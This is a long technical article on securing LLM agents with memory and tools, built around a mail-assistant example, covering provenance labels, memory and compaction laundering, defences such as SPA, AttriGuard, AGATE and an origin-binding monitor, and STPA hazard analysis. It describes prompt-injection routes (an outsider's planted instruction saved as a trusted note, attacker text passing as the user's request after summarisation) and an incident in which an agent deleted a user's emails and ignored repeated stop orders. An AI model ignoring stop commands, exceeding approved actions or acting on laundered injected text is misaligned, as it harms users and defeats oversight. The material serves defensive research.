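For copied content, changing a fact can be more informative than removing the passage that contains it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and checked which version the model repeated. This distinguishes a model that used the passages from one that already knew the answer. When they tried to distinguish the two by removing single passages, the scores were between 0.541 and 0.667, where 0.5 is guessing.

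An analyst could likewise change the outsider's address in the saved note and see whether the recipient of the next test email changes. If the billing document were also in the context, the analyst would have to make the same edit there. The method needs a specific value to trace, so it wouldn't help with the unreviewed draft. The model may also detect the edit. The largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested flagged the false fact in about a quarter of the cases.

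### What an actual rerun requires

To rerun the mail assistant safely, the analyst needs a simulated send_email, since otherwise every test would send another message. They also have to restore the agent's state from just before the decision, which is harder than saving its files and memory.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether copies restored from snapshots would reproduce the original run, using 24 saved states and a fixed program in place of the model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when 5% of tool calls failed at random and in 20 states when 20% did. They differed because the snapshots left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When the snapshots included it, all 24 matched. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the error, so an analyst should first rerun the unaltered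 history and compare it with the original log. With a hosted model, even a complete snapshot may not produce an identical run, so this comparison needs repeated runs.

Repeated runs also guard against mistaking luck for an effect. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run with several corrected versions, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible for the failure if any version succeeds. If an unaltered rerun would succeed 20% of the time, five versions that made no difference would still have a 67% chance of producing at least one success, and the step would be wrongly counted as responsible.

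*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs a counterfactual test before each tool call instead of after an incident. It gives the agent a version of the outside content with its instructions weakened and its facts kept as far as possible, and replays the original history so that the two runs don't diverge. If the agent no longer proposes roughly the same call, *AttriGuard* blocks the original call. No fixed attack succeeded in the paper's tests, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The method used about twice as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

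### Influence without permission

Even a perfect test of influence does not show whether the user permitted the action. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to write to the accountant and lets it look up the address. The assistant cannot send the email without the search result, so the result influences the tool call. But the email is legitimate because the user chose the recipient.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested this with 24 matched cases. They moved one necessary value, such as an account number, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result, while keeping the user's permission and the final action the same. They then scored each action by how much support it got from the user and from outside content. Moving the value made all 24 actions look more like attacks under both scoring models. On average, it changed the score more than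 replacing the action with an unauthorized one did.

They also tested AttriGuard, which blocked 47.1% of the authorized actions and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones in repeated tests on the matched cases, a difference that could be due to chance. It did better in complete runs on 14 other tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. In 12 of the 13 runs where it blocked an unauthorized call, the agent went on to do what the user had asked. But in all nine runs where it blocked an authorized call, the user did not get the intended outcome.

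## What happens to labels when content is stored, summarised and recalled later?

The untrusted label from the mail assistant's Monday session can protect Friday's email only if it is still attached to the note. But save_note writes a string, so if the memory store has no field for a label, it keeps only the text, a sentence about copying an outside address on invoice mail.

The table shows Friday's session under the rule that permits an email if the context is trusted or every recipient may read its contents. It assumes that the harness treats unlabelled notes as trusted, as Microsoft's framework does with unlabelled tools.

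| Friday's event | Context if the store kept the label | Context if the store kept only text |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for an invoice overview to go to the accountant | Trusted | Trusted |
| recall_notes returns the note | Untrusted | Trusted |
| search_docs returns the invoices | Untrusted; user, accountant | Trusted; user, accountant |
| Model proposes an email to the accountant and the outsider | Harness blocks it | Harness allows it |

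The outsider's sentence became trusted simply by passing through memory. The assistant had reworded it as a company habit, so nobody reading the note could tell where it came from.

### Three places where labels disappear

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, list the points at which a harness moves information from one place to another. Labels are especially easy to lose at three of them:

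| Transfer | How the label gets lost | What the harness should record |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to memory | The agent rewords a passage and the store keeps only the new text | Which pieces of text the entry came from, their labels, and who wrote it |
| Summarizing a long context (compaction) | A model condenses messages from different origins into one text | Labels before and after, which user instructions survived, and a pointer to the full transcript |
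| Handing work to another agent or session | The recipient treats the whole message as its user's request | Labels and permissions passed on, and the labels of the result |

Peters-Gill and colleagues' attack on three connected CaMeL agents used the third of these routes.

Keeping such records takes little time or storage. In Shah and Kathrotia's implementation, each one took a median of 13 to 82 microseconds and about half a kilobyte. They also planted faults in 120 simulated runs. With full records, they traced 98.3% of the faults to the right step, compared with 48.3% without the links between pieces of text and 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. They chose faults that their records were designed to catch, so the 98.3% is probably optimistic.

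In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the loss at the first transfer. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a third-party report. They then turned the conversations into notes using seven memory-writing methods, each run on seven models.

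In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave the unauthorized claim more authority than its source had. The other combination kept none of those claims. On average, the memory writers kept 26.0% of the unauthorized claims, and 17.8% of all unauthorized claims ended up with too much authority. So about two thirds of the claims they kept lost the limits on their use.

Better instructions help but don't solve the problem. When Zhan and colleagues told a basic memory writer to keep the claim, 67% of the surviving claims gained authority, compared with 12% when they also told it to preserve the source. Storing a separate label worked better, cutting unauthorized actions from 16.9% to 0.0% in a test of the whole process, while the agent still completed about 40% of its legitimate tasks. The labels could still be wrong, because they depended on a model's guess about which message best supported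 each note.

All of this can happen without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes agents whose own notes record permissions that no one granted in the history.

### SPA checks the plan and keeps the labels

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, store each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description for later planning. Each request from the user then goes through these steps:

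1. The planner reads the request, the list of tools and the descriptions of stored results. It never sees the stored values.
2. In a single call to a language model, it writes a complete plan. A plan has only six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, display something, branch, or loop.
3. A checker works out the label at every step before any tool runs. Retrieving a result restores its old label. If a tool call breaks the policy, the request fails, and the planner gets no second try.
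4. An interpreter runs the plan exactly as written and saves the results with their labels.

In the mail assistant, the planner would write the description of Monday's note before any tool opened the billing document, so the outsider couldn't influence the description.

The checker calculates the label of a step that uses the values x₁ to xₙ as follows:

label of step = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

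Here pc, the program-counter label, is the label on the control context (whatever determined that this step would run). It starts as the label of the user's request. Inside a branch, the checker joins pc with the condition's label, and inside a loop, with the label of the collection the loop iterates over.

This catches some implicit influence. Suppose Friday's plan sends the overview immediately if the saved note says no draft is needed, and otherwise displays a draft. The recipient and the figures are the user's own, but the condition depends on the untrusted note, so pc is untrusted in both branches. A policy that requires trusted input for send_email therefore rejects the plan. After the branch, pc returns to its earlier value. Sabelfeld and Myers preferred this kind of advance analysis for ordinary programs, and SPA can use it because its plans have explicit branches.

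Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on a version they made by splitting its 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests:

| Requests per task | Stored values | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One | None | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several | Visible to the planner | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
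| Several | Hidden | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several | Hidden | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The checker had rejected the plan in two of the runs counted as successes in the last row, so the benchmark probably miscounted them. With the checks on, later plans retrieved the stored result they needed in 89.9% of cases. That figure drops to 73.4% if misses include cases where the earlier request had failed to store the result.

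These results show the drawback of the checks much more clearly than the benefit. The checks blocked nearly half the tasks the agent could otherwise complete, but attacks rarely succeeded even when the planner could read everything in memory. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of delayed poisoning.

SPA can block legitimate actions partly because it sets one trust requirement for all of a tool's arguments. Under a strict policy, for example, it would reject an email to the accountant that quotes the billing document. Girrens and Wang suggest adding separate requirements for each argument, which FIDES already allows.

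### Binding a memory's authority to its origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a monitor that decides, when the agent writes a memory, what that memory may be used for. Content from the user or a trusted tool may determine a consequential action. The agent's own notes may inform an answer, and outside content cannot authorise an action. The same restriction applies to a note derived from outside content, however the agent words it.

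Before a consequential action, the monitor looks at the value that matters for security, such as the recipient of an email. It allows the action in any of three cases:

- No untrusted memory supplied the value.
- At least two independent trusted sources confirm it.
- The user approves that exact action, with an approval that works only once.

On Friday, the monitor would stop the email to the outsider and ask the user, because the address came from the billing document and no trusted source confirms it. But it would probably let the unreviewed draft through, because the accountant's address came from the user and the rule doesn't depend on why the assistant skipped the review.

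Louck wrote a mathematical model of the monitor and checked it with TLC, a model checker. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. TLC established three results about it:

| Basis for deciding what a memory may do | Can untrusted content cause a consequential action without confirmation or approval? |
|---|---|
| The memory's wording, or a record of derivation that rewording can break | Yes |
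| Its origin, but without recording the origin at the time of writing | Yes |
| Its origin, recorded at the time of writing | No, in all 3,270 reachable states |

To go beyond this small model, Louck also used TLC to confirm that no single step breaks a safety condition, starting from every state that satisfies it, including states the model can't reach. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions. A fully machine-checked proof of the general case remains open.

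The guarantee assumes that the harness assigns every origin label correctly, from an authenticated channel. It also assumes the attacker can't alter those labels, break the cryptography or control the user's approval channel. The protection fails if the attacker controls two of the confirming sources.

The model also leaves out the hardest practical step, which is working out which documents a new note came from. When the agent rewords a memory in the model, the text changes but the recorded origin stays the same. A real harness has to determine the origin itself. If it can't, it must give the note the most restrictive label in the context, which brings back label creep. The proof therefore shows that correct origins are enough to prevent these attacks in the model, but not that a harness can determine them.

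In tests on eight models, all older than the current generation, the undefended agent carried out 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that disguised their origin. With Louck's monitor, none succeeded, and the agent could still perform every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. Unconfirmed actions based on outside content always needed the user's approval. With Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without the monitor and in none of 96 with it.

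Louck's stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES let 84% of the direct attacks through because it treated everything in memory as trusted. The stand-in is a reasonable test of an agent that drops labels when it stores content, but Costa and colleagues' published design for FIDES attaches labels to stored data, so the 84% figure doesn't apply to it.

### When a summary takes the user's place

Within a single long session, an agent can also lose track of where content came from. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read, the harness has a model summarize the earlier messages and continues from the summary. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, found that attacker text could pass as the user's in the summaries of five coding agents that first turn the conversation into plain text. This did not happen in four agents that keep each message's role as separate data.

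Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied how compaction affects Progent, a defence that derives a list of permitted actions from the user's request. Progent reads the request from the position of the latest user message. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the harness had put the summary in that position. Progent would therefore treat a model's summary of the conversation as the user's request.

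They confirmed that the position matters by moving the summary. Progent named the attacker's account or address in 16 of 30 new policies when the summary was a user message, and in none of 28 when it was a tool result.

Current models usually flag planted instructions when they write a summary. When the attacker's account appeared in such an instruction, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 marked it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. They rarely did so when the attacker presented the account as ordinary information. In one test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked about a notice that listed a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. A policy derived from the user's own words never allowed payment to the account in the notice. A policy derived from the summary allowed it in 290 of 320 cases (91%), or in 59% of cases when a stronger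 model wrote the policy.

A better summarizer can't fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. Fei and colleagues proved that, for any system that sees only text without its author,

p_L − p_A ≤ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If TV is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of legitimate records, it must accept at least 85% of the forgeries. An outsider who phrases the billing instruction exactly like a real company rule brings TV close to zero.

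One remedy lets the agent read the summary but gives the authorizer only the original user messages. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and carries the message unchanged through every compaction. It also tags the complete list in order, so that nobody can drop, repeat or rearrange messages unnoticed. If a check fails, the authorizer receives nothing and permits no actions.

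They tested this in 40 attacked AgentDojo runs, with the older GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Policy derived from | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest request only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| User's tagged messages | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| User's tagged messages | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
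| Original request, before compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

Simply moving the summary worked almost as well as the tags here. The two differ when a request depends on an earlier message. In the rent test, a policy based only on the latest request left the recipient unrestricted every time, because the user had given the account number in an earlier message.

For the mail assistant, this would block the second recipient even if the note had lost its label, because the user named only the accountant. If the user had asked the assistant to send the overview to "the usual people", the names would have to come from the note, and the limit on text-only systems would apply again. Fei and colleagues point out that memory files and messages between agents can take the user's place in the same way. In all 78 transcripts of delegated work that they collected from Claude Code, the parent agent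 wrote the first "user" message.

### AGATE's record of sources and permissions

*AGATE*, from September 2026, keeps records of permission and origin across a series of tool calls and uses no language model to make decisions. Its authorization ledger accepts only the operator's settings and approvals reported by the harness, so a claim in a memory file that the user approved all future refunds creates no permission. Each approval applies to one session and one exact set of arguments, and by default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

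AGATE also registers the files and text that the agent reads, then looks for copied fragments of them in later calls. A separate ledger detects repeated requests. When the agent tries to write to a protected memory file, AGATE saves a draft and waits for the operator's approval. In the mail assistant, the operator would have to recognize that a plausible note about company billing came from an outsider.

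The paper's 153 attack-chain records comprise 76 from incidents and earlier studies, 49 that test different ways of delivering an attack, and 28 that fill gaps in coverage. A record needs only an observed execution or refusal to be included, so 153 is not the number of times the defence was tested. In the delivery tests, which ran without AGATE, agents carried out 12 of 46 attacks with an openly suspicious story and 23 of 52 written as routine work. The scenarios differed between the two groups, so wording may not be the only reason for the gap.

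The tests of AGATE itself are smaller. On 12 business scenarios, the researchers varied which tools the operator had permitted:

| Tools permitted | Denials for lack of permission | Denials for the origin of data or a protected path |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 5 | 23 |
| Only those each scenario needs | 5 | 16 |
| None | 11 | 8 |

These are counts of blocked calls, and one attack can produce several, so they don't show how many attacks AGATE prevented. In one scenario, AGATE blocked a call to delete mail permanently, but the agent reworded the arguments and the next call got through. In another test, 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios triggered denials, mostly because the agent had legitimately reused text. The study doesn't compare the same platform and model with and without AGATE, so it can't show how much AGATE lowers the attack success rate.

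Rebuilding the history from AGATE's stored events gave the same graph as the live system in all 63 scenarios on both platforms. The rebuilt graph is useful for an investigation, but it can't reveal an event that AGATE never recorded.

### Mixed notes, old memories and unseen effects

In one of *AGATE*'s deployments, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after a tool reported that it had finished, and no matching event appeared in the record. A mail assistant could have the same problem if its mail server forwarded messages after send_email returned. Shah and Kathrotia also describe a hidden store on the model's side. Some servers keep the model's internal state between requests to save time. In 25 of 63 cases from an earlier study, this state affected a decision after the harness had removed the text that produced it.

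Notes with mixed origins are a problem even when every record is complete. Suppose Monday's note contains both the supplier's payment terms and the user's own wish to receive invoices as PDFs. If the harness labels the whole note as untrusted, the user's preference loses its authority. If it labels the note as trusted, the outsider's sentence gains authority. Shah and Kathrotia suggest four ways around this:

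- summarizing trusted and untrusted messages separately
- tracking the origin of each claim
- replacing old tool results with placeholders instead of summarizing them
- keeping untrusted results in variables, as FIDES does

For the mail assistant, separate notes would be the simplest option. But they don't help when one claim depends on both sources, such as a payment date calculated from the user's instructions and the supplier's terms. That claim has to stay untrusted unless someone endorses it.

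Memories from before the company introduced labels are even harder to handle, because the missing information may no longer exist. Fei and colleagues' limit applies here too, so a classifier that reads only the notes' text can't reliably separate real preferences from good imitations. AGATE's design treats stored content that predates a session as external material. This is cautious, but it takes authority away from genuine preferences too. If the original session logs survive, an analyst may be able to trace a note to its source, which is why Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the relevant messages for as long as the memory exists.

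Labels can also disappear later if the harness has limited space for them. AGATE keeps at most 20,000 text fragments, with up to 512 from each source, and removes the oldest first. About 39 long documents fill that space. If the mail assistant read that many between Monday and Friday, the fragments from the billing document could be gone before the outsider's address appeared in an email.

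## What does a control analysis (STPA) find that tracing paths and data does not?

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, although nobody had attacked the agent. In a post that Willison quotes, she says she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the resulting summary left out her instruction. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she ordered the agent to stop three times, and it carried on. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, she had to intervene physically.

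An attack graph of this case would be empty. A strict integrity policy might have blocked the deletions, because the agent had read mail from strangers, but it would have allowed the same deletions in a folder of Yue's own drafts. Fei and colleagues' method of carrying the user's own messages through compaction would have preserved her instruction. But they designed it to defend against attackers, and a company has to notice that its safety depends on such an instruction before it thinks of protecting the instruction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists the loss of safety instructions during compaction as a risk that needs no attacker.

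An analyst can use STPA to find this kind of failure in advance, because the method starts from the agent's commands and the situations in which each one does harm.

### Accidents as failures of control

STPA is based on STAMP, an accident model in which a system is safe as long as its controllers keep its behaviour within certain limits. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a car ferry service in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries moved the parked cars, the devices worked as designed, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

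An analyst describes the system as a set of control loops with these elements:

| Term | Meaning | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Whatever makes decisions to reach a goal | The model with its harness; above it, the user |
| Controlled process | What the controller acts on | The mail account and the memory |
| Control action | A command from the controller to the process | A call to send_email or save_note |
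| Feedback | Information that comes back to the controller | Delivery results and recalled notes |
| Process model | The controller's picture of the process and its surroundings | What the context contains about who gets invoices and what the user has approved |
| Control algorithm | The rule for choosing a command | Whatever the language model does with that context |

Many accidents happen because a controller's process model, its representation of the system it controls, is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's computer registered a landing when the spacecraft was still 40 metres up, and shut down the engines. That command would have been right if the spacecraft had landed.

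### Losses, hazards and the control structure

In the first step, the analyst lists the losses that the people involved would find unacceptable. For the mail assistant, three will do:

- **L1:** An outsider obtains confidential information.
- **L2:** An email in the user's name commits the user to something unwanted.
- **L3:** Work that depends on an email doesn't get done.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in the worst case.

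| Hazard | Possible losses |
|---|---|
| **H1:** The assistant sends confidential content to someone the user hasn't authorized | L1 |
| **H2:** The assistant sends a message that the user wanted to review first | L1, L2 |
| **H3:** The assistant works under a standing instruction that the user never gave or has withdrawn | L1, L2, L3 |
| **H4:** A message the user asked for doesn't go out in time | L3 |

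The planted sentence isn't on the list because it is a cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming causes this early, since an analyst with one cause in mind can easily overlook others. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint. The constraint for H2 is that the assistant must not send a message before any review the user has asked for.

The second step is to draw the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming up:

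```
Company administrator
   |  edit rights, permitted tools        ^  access logs
User
   |  requests, approvals, corrections    ^  answers, drafts
Assistant (model and harness)
   |  send_email, save_note               ^  delivery results, recalled notes
Mail account and memory
```

A downward arrow means only that one part can send commands to another. Leveson and Thomas stress that the receiving part may not obey them, so the notation suits an LLM that doesn't always follow instructions.

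The drawing already shows a flaw. The user is responsible for the assistant's standing instructions but can't use any of the four tools to see what is in memory or delete a note. A user who discovers a false note can only ask the assistant to save another one that contradicts it. An attack graph can't show this flaw because a missing connection isn't a step anyone can take.

### Eight unsafe control actions

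In the third step, the analyst asks, for each command, when a hazard would result from the controller withholding it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late.

| Command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or held too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| send_email | The assistant doesn't send the overview before the accountant's deadline (H4) | The assistant sends invoices to an address the user hasn't authorized (H1) | The assistant sends the overview before the user has approved the draft (H2) | Not applicable, because a message goes out all at once |
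| save_note | The assistant doesn't save the user's request to see all drafts (H2) | The assistant saves an outsider's instruction as a company habit (H3) | The assistant saves a new accountant's address after the next overview has gone to the old one (H1) | The memory drops the request to see drafts while the user still relies on it (H2), or keeps a rule in force after the user has withdrawn it (H3) |

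The outsider's attack accounts for the two entries under "Given", and a planted instruction to skip drafts could cause a third, the email sent too early. The other five can happen without an outsider or any tainted data. Labels might not help with the former accountant, for example, because the invoices' list of permitted readers may still include that person.

Two of the five are things the assistant fails to do. Information-flow control can block a call but can't require one. Doshi and colleagues derived a requirement to act for their calendar agent, which had leaked a private appointment. They listed what each person affected by the agent values and turned each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so notifications must leave out private details. The other attendees value timely news, so the agent must notify them promptly after every change. An agent that never sent email would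 meet the first requirement but fail the second.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, meaning there is no fifth way for a command to be unsafe. The table can still be incomplete, because the analyst has to think of the situations that go into each cell.

### A poisoned note as a false process model

The fourth step is to explain how each hazard could come about. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts the explanations into four classes, according to where the control loop first goes wrong. Here they are for H1:

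| Class | Where the loop goes wrong | Why invoices reach an unauthorized person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller has correct information and still gives an unsafe command | The context shows that the address belongs to an outsider, and the model adds it anyway |
| 2 | The controller's information is wrong, late or missing | A saved note presents the outsider's address as part of the company's routine |
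| 3 | The command is right but goes wrong on its way to the process | The model names the accountant, and the harness fills in an outdated address |
| 4 | The command arrives intact, but the process responds unexpectedly | The mail server forwards a copy under a rule that somebody set up years ago |

In the last two classes the model makes no mistake, so testing it alone would never reveal them.

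The poisoned note belongs to class 2. On Friday, the assistant's process model includes a rule that invoice mail goes to an extra address. If the rule were genuine, adding the address would be correct. The handbook gives four reasons why a process model can be false, and all of them apply here:

- The controller receives wrong information. The billing document contains a rule that the company never made.
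- The controller misreads correct information. The search result shows that an outsider edited the document, but the assistant's summary still turns the sentence into a company habit.
- The information comes too late. The user corrects the rule after Friday's email has gone.
- The design doesn't provide the information. Nothing tells the assistant whether the user has ever confirmed the note.

The last reason suggests adding a link, a repair that an analyst looking for links to cut could easily miss. The assistant could show the user each standing instruction before first applying it. This would also catch a false note caused by an innocent mistake in summarizing. A plausible false rule could still get through, as with AGATE's approval step for memory files.

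Yue's agent had a false process model too, because its context no longer contained the condition that she had to approve each action. Thomas also applies the four categories of unsafe commands to changes in the process model, so an analyst can ask what happens if the controller never records a fact, records it wrongly or late, or stops keeping it up to date. By asking these questions about "the user must approve deletions", the analyst can find Yue's case without considering an attacker.

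### Adding the adversary with STPA-Sec

Young and Leveson presented STPA-Sec, a security extension of STPA, in 2013. It keeps the first three steps, but in the fourth the analyst also considers how an adversary could cause each scenario, whether by introducing a flaw into the control algorithm or by injecting, faking, altering, intercepting or reading the feedback and commands. In the mail assistant, the outsider's planted sentence is injected feedback.

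The outsider therefore enters the analysis last, whereas an attack graph starts from facts that include the outsider's abilities. The argument for this order is that defenders seldom know who will attack or why, but they do know which losses would be unacceptable. The order also favours fixes that work whatever the cause. For example, the approval rule for unnamed recipients would block even an address that the model added by mistake. However, STPA-Sec has no equivalent of the attack graph's smallest cut or its automatic search for every route.

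The focus on commands can also be a weakness when the loss is a leak. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, which discusses over-the-air vehicle software updates, criticizes the original method for neglecting problems that don't affect safety, and organizes the analysis around data flows instead. The mail assistant's control structure has the same gap, because it shows that the assistant can send mail but not that the email could include a paragraph from a confidential invoice.

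### Studies of systems that contain AI

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, applied a modified STPA to a simple chatbot that recommends hiking trails, which it looks up through an outside service. The chatbot had almost no safeguards of its own. They used GPT-4o to help list 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They say they wouldn't otherwise have thought of some of the hazards, such as that the chatbot might send hikers into ecologically sensitive areas.

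They then designed safeguards for three of the hazards and analysed those too. This second analysis found that their first design included a monitoring dashboard but no procedure to ensure that anyone looked at it. That finding is probably better evidence for the method's value than the long list of 50 hazards. The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten, and many of the 50 are missing features, such as poor personalization.

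Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, went through the control loop part by part and compiled a table of reasons people lose control of an AI system, for analysts to use as prompts. For example, the people in charge may react too slowly, misjudge what the AI can do, or depend on it so much that they won't switch it off. Many of the table's rows applied when the researchers tried it on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to search chats for bomb threats.

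The table covers only a human controller supervising a process that contains an AI. It excludes AI controllers, malicious people and interactions between several agents. It therefore applies to the user's supervision of the mail assistant, but not to the assistant's control of the mail account or the outsider's attack.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of an agent with tools. It uses public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI company might use a coding agent internally. The control structure has three controllers (a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent) and seven control actions, and the analysis lists 22 unsafe control actions. A language model generated about 250 scenarios to explain them, and a second instance of the model grouped the scenarios into 35 types.

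The main example is an oversight team that sends the command to shut down the agent after the harmful output has occurred. The team's decision procedure may take too long, or the warning may reach the team late. In the reconstructed company, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. By then, automated systems may already have picked up the agent's code.

Several of the 35 types also fit a mail assistant:

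- A shutdown command works only if the agent cooperates. Yue's stop messages seem to have had this weakness, since she sent them through the chat.
- The agent favours finishing its task over obeying a stop signal.
- Someone withdraws a permission, but the agent keeps using a stored credential. A poisoned note behaves similarly when it outlasts the outsider's edit rights.

Carlucci and colleagues used a different method, FRAM, to look for gradual decline in controls that work as designed. They found, for example, that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. A user who approves the mail assistant's drafts could do the same.

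Using a language model for this work adds another system that can go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool. The hazards include unlogged model calls and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The tampered description is much the same problem as the planted sentence in the billing document.

### How far can a company rely on the results?

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older hazard analyses, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, in less time and for less money. This summary comes from STPA's own developers, and the comparisons predate LLM agents. There is less evidence for AI systems. Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that any of the hazards they identified occurs in practice, which would require a company's internal data.

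The method also provides no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas intend it as a worst-case analysis, in which an unsafe command stays on the list even if a safeguard exists. They suggest ranking the results by the losses they can lead to. This hardly helps for the mail assistant, because seven of the eight entries can lead to L1. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings, because estimates from public documents would look more precise than they are. Success rates like those of Yang and colleagues could be used to estimate the likelihood of a poisoned note, but they don't cover how often a summary drops a request for approval.

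Different analysts will also get different results. Carlucci and colleagues accept this as normal for such methods, which are meant to open the analyst's judgements to inspection. Thomas replies that the four classes of scenario make results more consistent and less dependent on the analyst, and may allow proofs that the scenarios cover every case. He adds that the new procedure has found causes that people had overlooked in every project so far. This favours the new procedure, but it also means that earlier STPA analyses had gaps.

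The choice of boundary matters just as much. The handbook advises including whatever the designers can control. If the team that builds the mail assistant leaves out the document store because it considers the store another department's responsibility, it will never consider withdrawing the outsider's edit rights as a solution. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that an analysis is valid only within its chosen frame, and that the more detailed the frame is, the more readily people will assume that a system that passes the analysis is safe. Barrett and colleagues agree that no hazard analysis can guarantee finding every hazard.

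### A controller without a written algorithm

The handbook's main example is an aircraft's brake computer. During landing, the wheel speed signal can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The computer then treats the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake. An engineer can find and correct this flaw in the computer's specification, but can't do the same for a language model because it doesn't have one.

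*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a delivery drone flown by a neural network. Examining every combination of situation and action would take far too much computation, so the method divides the flight into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and looks for failures in each phase through experiments that vary conditions such as sensor noise and wind. It uses the failures to improve the training, but gives no formal guarantee. For the mail assistant, the equivalent would be to test saving, recalling and sending separately under many wordings, much as the researchers who measured memory attacks did.

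Barrett and colleagues reply more generally that STPA has always included human controllers, whose decisions are also hard to inspect. They concede that an AI may differ greatly from a human in speed and in its capacity for large-scale deception. They also argue that if no effective control structure is possible for some future system, the analysis is still useful because it shows designers that they shouldn't build it.

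Most of the analysis of the mail assistant doesn't need the missing algorithm. Sending an unreviewed draft is hazardous whatever makes the model do it, so the first three steps don't depend on how the model works. In the fourth step, scenarios of classes 3 and 4 involve no wrong decision by the model, and those of class 2 begin with bad information, which an analyst can often read in the context. Only class 1 requires an explanation of the model's choice. For that class, the analyst can assume that the model will sometimes give the unsafe command for no identifiable reason, and put the safeguard in the harness, where it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

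## Can the safety rules from a control analysis be enforced on a working agent?

A harness can enforce a safety constraint only after someone has turned it into a test that code can apply to a tool call. "The agent must not disclose private information" isn't such a test, because code can't determine which words of an email are private. In January 2026, Doshi and colleagues proposed using STPA to find the safety requirements, then enforcing them with information-flow control and rules about the order of tool calls.

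### From a leaked appointment to two rules

Their example is the calendar agent whose notification email revealed the user's medical appointment. The user adds the appointment from 12 to 1 pm, and the agent finds a work meeting at the same hour. The user agrees to move the meeting to 3 pm but never agrees to tell the colleague why.

The analysis moves from the people affected to two formal rules:

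| Step | Privacy | Timely news |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | The user | The other attendees |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential event details (time, location, title, description) and nothing private, unless the user authorizes it | After every update, the agent promptly notifies all other attendees |
| Formal rule | An event's details are private to people who don't attend it, and anything derived from them is at least as private. An email must exclude data that is private to its recipient | Directly after each call to update_event, the agent calls send_email once for every attendee |

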